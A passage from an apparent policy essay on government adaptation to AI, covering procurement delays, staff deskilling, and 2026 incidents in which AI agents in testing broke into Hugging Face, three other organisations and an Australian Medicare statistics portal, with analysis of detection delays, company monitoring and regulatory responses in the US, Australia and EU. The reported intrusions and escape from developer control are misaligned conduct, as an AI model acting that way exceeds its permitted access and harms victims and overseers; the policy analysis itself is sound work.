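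Luukas Ilves, who used to run the Estonian government's information technology, expects a flood of AI-written permit applications, grant proposals and requests for official records. His interviewer in ChinaTalk's *The Agentic State* had made one request for American government records in seven years, then five in two weeks. Ilves also points out that citizens who use AI to write software may now have better technology than their governments. The British trials show how slowly a careful public body moves. The Department for Work and Pensions began its trial in October 2024 and published the results in January 2026. By then it had given all its staff a free version of Copilot, so the evaluation came too late to inform that decision.

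Whether the delay does lasting harm depends on whether the agency can then answer requests faster than they arrive. Suppose a records office receives 100 requests a week and can answer 100. AI raises the number of requests to 150, and the office builds up a backlog of 5,200 in the two years it takes to buy its own tool. If the tool lets it answer 170 a week, the backlog shrinks by 20 a week and is gone after five more years. If the tool lets it answer only 150, the backlog stays at 5,200. If requests have meanwhile risen to 200 a week, the backlog keeps growing with either tool.

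The difference in speed is therefore temporary if outsiders' use of AI levels off and the agency ends up with spare capacity. Even then, the people who sent requests in the first years wait a long time. Ilves wants governments to redesign services around AI agents instead of adding obstacles for applicants. For instance, the records office could publish its most requested files in a form that software can read, so that many people would no longer need to request them.

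The delay matters much more when an agency has adversaries. A two-year-old model can still sort requests for records well, because that task does not get harder when a better model comes out. But it may be useless for detecting forged documents or defending a hospital's network, since forgers and hackers will be using the latest model. If the agency takes two years to buy each generation of AI, it will stay behind them for as long as the technology keeps improving, even if it buys excellent tools each time.

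Governments can shorten the delay by approving a type of tool once and letting agencies upgrade it without a new tender, or by employing their own developers. France has an in-house incubator for public-sector AI, which Nagar and Eaves recommend as one way to keep up with the technology, and some civil servants in Singapore build their own software with AI. But some of the delay protects people. If Australia's welfare agency had spent a year checking whether averaging incomes was lawful, it might never have started Robodebt. Governments would do better to speed up purchases of tools that sort and search than purchases of tools that decide whether someone owes money.

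### Losing the skill to check

Even a good tool that arrives on time may weaken the people who are supposed to check it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, calls this danger "capacity dissolution", in which an institution keeps producing good work while its staff and the public lose the ability to explain, challenge or change that work.

Yao distinguishes this from ordinary loss of skill, in which someone becomes worse at doing a task alone. A benefits agency might still have an appeals office and experts who could calculate every payment by hand. But if caseworkers no longer know why a rule exists, and claimants never learn how to question a decision, hardly anyone uses either. The loss becomes apparent only when something goes wrong and somebody has to explain the system or do without it. Before then, the agency seems to be improving, because its letters are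 clearer and its decisions faster.

Yao imagines an AI system that carries out every task perfectly, and asks what people would still need to learn. Yao's answer includes the ability to set goals, give reasons and refuse. This is a useful reply to the idea that better AI removes the need for human judgement, but Yao offers no data, so the argument can't show whether people lose that judgement, or how fast.

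Medicine provides some data on the narrower question of whether using AI weakens people's skills. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain the drop. But the rate fell within months, among doctors who had practised the skill for years.

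Agencies can measure how often officials miss errors in AI-written drafts. Airport security systems insert false images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to see whether staff notice them. A benefits agency could similarly plant 40 errors in its AI-written drafts. If officials caught 24 of these, or 60%, and also found 30 real errors, the drafts probably contained about 50 real errors, and officials missed about 20 of them. The estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The exercise also gives officials practice in disagreeing with the software, but an official who has eight hours to review sixty files would still need a smaller workload.

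## How governments responded to the AI break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that companies were still testing or training entered computer systems without permission. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations, and an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The United States, Australia and the European Union had to respond. Comparing their responses at each step of the adaptation loop can show whether AI, the companies that make it or ordinary politics was the deciding factor.

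### Who noticed, and how late

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Anthropic announced its three break-ins on 30 July, although they had happened in tests dating back to April.

The Australian break-in took much longer to become public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in late November.

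| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens files on the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
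| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

For up to 54 of the 92 days, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency, and the news took nine more days to reach the prime minister's office.

The first delay comes closest to being an effect of AI technology itself. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and found the break-in only when it went back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No staff could watch that many runs as they happened, but OpenAI decided how many to start and how closely to monitor them. Human hackers also go unnoticed for long periods. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, yet it learned of this break-in from OpenAI.

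The second delay came from a company's decision about evidence it controlled. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that reporting such incidents was voluntary and that they would welcome a duty to report them, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. OpenAI admitted at the hearing that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

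Ordinary bureaucracy explains most of the last nine days. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and a weekend passed before they began to test the claim. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. There is no sign that this caused any delay.

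A reporting deadline would have shortened only the delay between discovering the break-in and reporting it. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, Australia would have known by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the break-in. To shorten the delay between the break-in and its discovery, a law would have to require companies to monitor their agents more closely.

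European experience also suggests that a duty to report is not enough. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said in November that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her as saying that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

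### Agreement on the cause

It took about six weeks to establish what had happened at Hugging Face, much less time than it has taken to reach agreement about social media. OpenAI and the research groups METR and Redwood published separate accounts on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Outside investigators could work this quickly only because a company kept records of its agents and let others study them. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained to the Senate that AI companies had "not been fully transparent" about losing control of unreleased models. Their letter gives no example of a company concealing anything, and the signatories want stricter regulation. But OpenAI knew about the Australian break-in for 29 days without reporting it, which supports their complaint.

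A company's control of evidence is an old problem, as the British Horizon scandal showed, and it would also arise with a drug or a car. Better access to records would solve much of it without changing AI itself.

The Australian government has also kept evidence from the public. In September it ordered a rapid review, run by the prime minister's department with several other agencies, including Services Australia. In November it published the review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that national security was the reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The defence minister said the review showed the country had "really good cybersecurity protections".

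Outsiders cannot check that claim. They also cannot tell whether the agencies independently confirmed that the agent saw no personal information or relied on OpenAI's assurance. The nine-day delay inside the government became public only because Fatima Payman, a senator from Western Australia, requested the emails. Parliament acted as an outside check on the government, whose secrecy had nothing to do with AI.

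### Decisions in Washington

By early September, senators from both parties were preparing an AI safety bill that they might introduce within a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The bill would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). It would also have let the government block unsafe models, but it would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wanted Congress to set a minimum standard and let states go further.

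Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted much more. On 23 and 24 September, they introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would also halt the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of its provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both bills went to committees.

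In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. At the end of that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed that the agency was investigating the leading AI companies. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it is not evidence of a quick response to the break-ins.

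President Trump chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An earlier executive order from his administration had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

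Democrats won both houses of Congress in the elections of 3 November, and 56% of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new group of more than two dozen House members from both parties who plan to write AI bills. The group also intends to establish the causes when an AI system malfunctions and to advise Congress. It would do this partly through its members' contacts in industry, so it could end up relying on the companies it is asking about.

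Many of the November proposals deal directly with the failures in the Australian case. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer want companies to report safety incidents, and want government-assigned testers to check models before release or wide internal use. Checks before internal use matter because the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal one, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. Karen Kornbluh, who campaigns for AI regulation, lists several more proposals in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026). One, from Senator Mark Kelly, would give government experts six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards that each level requires.

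### Why Congress had not passed a law

Ordinary causes explain much of why there was no federal law by December. The current Congress ends in early January, and its unfinished bills lapse with it. In the next one, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take two thirds of both houses, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed these veto points for weak American policymaking in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

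Legislators also disagree about who should do the work. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' jurisdiction. Committees had such rivalries long before language models existed.

Recent Supreme Court rulings make it harder for Congress to leave the problem to an agency. Kornbluh points out that the Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. If Congress wrote a vague safety law, the agency in charge might change its policy with each president and lose in court when it applied the law to something new. Kornbluh therefore wants a statute with specific duties, fixed deadlines and default rules that take effect if an agency misses a deadline.

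AI companies have tried to influence the outcome by drafting laws and spending on elections. Anthropic gave members of Congress its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require the largest developers to test models, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. But the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

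Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on reporting and outside evaluation, even though it borrows wording from AI laws that California passed in September. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer one national rule with a high threshold for intervention. Samuel Insull, for example, promoted state regulation of electricity partly to protect his own business. The bill is therefore evidence of lobbying by an AI company, not of AI changing how Congress works.

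### Decisions in Canberra and Brussels

Australia's government began the year optimistic that existing institutions could adapt to AI. In April, it compared AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies in its reply to a Senate inquiry, *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), and said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks. In July, Andrew Charlton, a member of the government, said that it would pursue AI safety through every relevant agency instead of a single one, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

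By 10 November the government wanted a dedicated AI safety regulator with the power to impose large penalties on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent tests or failed to report incidents quickly. The review also asked officials to consider a new crime of "failure to prevent", for companies that take no reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

The break-in probably explains why the government changed its mind about a regulator, but not the whole plan. In mid-July, about two months before OpenAI told his government anything, Albanese had already promised mandatory AI standards for 2027 (Capital Brief, *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*). The government's timetable for legislation has not changed. Australia also had a parliamentary committee on AI before the break-in became public (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation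 and policy*, 2026). This was apparently the committee that questioned OpenAI in October, so parliament did not have to create a forum for the hearing.

The EU had less to decide because it had passed the AI Act in 2024. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That was less than six weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the AI Office might have sent the requests even without it. Some covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. According to ECO, the Commission did not send OpenAI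 and Anthropic specific questions about the break-ins until 6 November, nearly four months after Hugging Face's disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises an earlier Euronews report that linked the first requests to the break-ins.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, because it mainly regulates models already on the market. An official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face (quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest this reading, and a court may have to settle the question.

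EU lawmakers had expected most harm to follow release, as Narayanan and Kapoor once did. AI affected the EU's response by causing harm at a stage that the law largely did not regulate. This was not a reflexive effect, because although the AI Office faced a problem that its rules did not clearly cover, its ability to investigate and write new rules had not changed.

### What bound the companies by December

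| | United States | Australia | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety law before the break-ins | Some state laws | No dedicated law | AI Act |
| Main response | Voluntary accord, inquiries, rival bills | Review, plan for a regulator | Requests for information |
| New legal duties by early December | None from Congress | None | None, but existing duties became enforceable in August |
| Next step | New Congress in January | Bill in 2027 | Possible formal investigation |

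Only the EU had broad, enforceable safety rules for the leading models. The Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. Virkkunen said requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow. By early December, the Commission had not announced a penalty over the break-ins.

Australia had promised a great deal but had not changed any legal duties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations are for officials to "consider" mandatory reporting, and include no rule or start date. The Guardian reported that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the portal. When reporters asked Albanese whether the break-in would have violated the proposed laws, he did not answer directly.

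In the United States, the accord left enforcement to the companies that had signed it. State laws went further. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report some serious incidents. It mostly covers incidents that involve injury, death or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, and the break-ins injured nobody. New York's AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

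Some repairs did not need a new law. Services Australia started to repair its portal within days of reading OpenAI's email. In October, security researchers used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language, and the Australian government took several websites offline to fix them. This reflexive effect was helpful, because AI revealed a problem in a public institution before an attacker had exploited the problem. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, wants the government to use such AI tools itself.

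A regulator would also need people who can test models, such as those Britain's AI Security Institute already employs. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find them. Without them, the new agency could have the power to impose large penalties but still depend on companies to tell it when a penalty is warranted.

### What the comparison can show

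The EU, Australia and the United States faced the same companies and similar models but responded differently. The EU used a law it already had, Australia's government announced a regulator, and the American president relied on promises while Congress debated. These differences suggest that AI itself did not determine how governments responded. Institutional design explains part of the variation. Australia's prime minister leads the majority in the lower house and can expect it to pass his bills, although he needs other parties' votes in the Senate. An American president and Congress can block each other for years.

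The Australian and US governments also had different interests. An agent had entered an Australian government portal, while the United States is home to OpenAI and Anthropic and gains most from their growth. It is therefore hard to say how much of the contrast in their responses comes from the design of their institutions and how much from what each government wanted, though both explanations are political.

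But comparing the three governments cannot reveal an effect that AI had on all of them. American, Australian and European officials all depended on companies to explain what had happened, and even the companies learned some of it late. If agents are making events harder for everyone to notice, every government will be slow. A better test would compare how long victims and governments took to find out about these break-ins with how long they took to find out about similar ones by human hackers.

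The case is also unusually favourable to adaptation, because the known break-ins were an obvious news story, did little lasting damage and came to light just before an American election. The comparison leaves out undiscovered break-ins.

Governments have also had little time to act. Congress took six months to pass a car safety law after the General Motors scandal of 1966. By the start of December, less than five months had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure, so the lack of an American law does not yet show that Congress is slower with AI than it was with cars.
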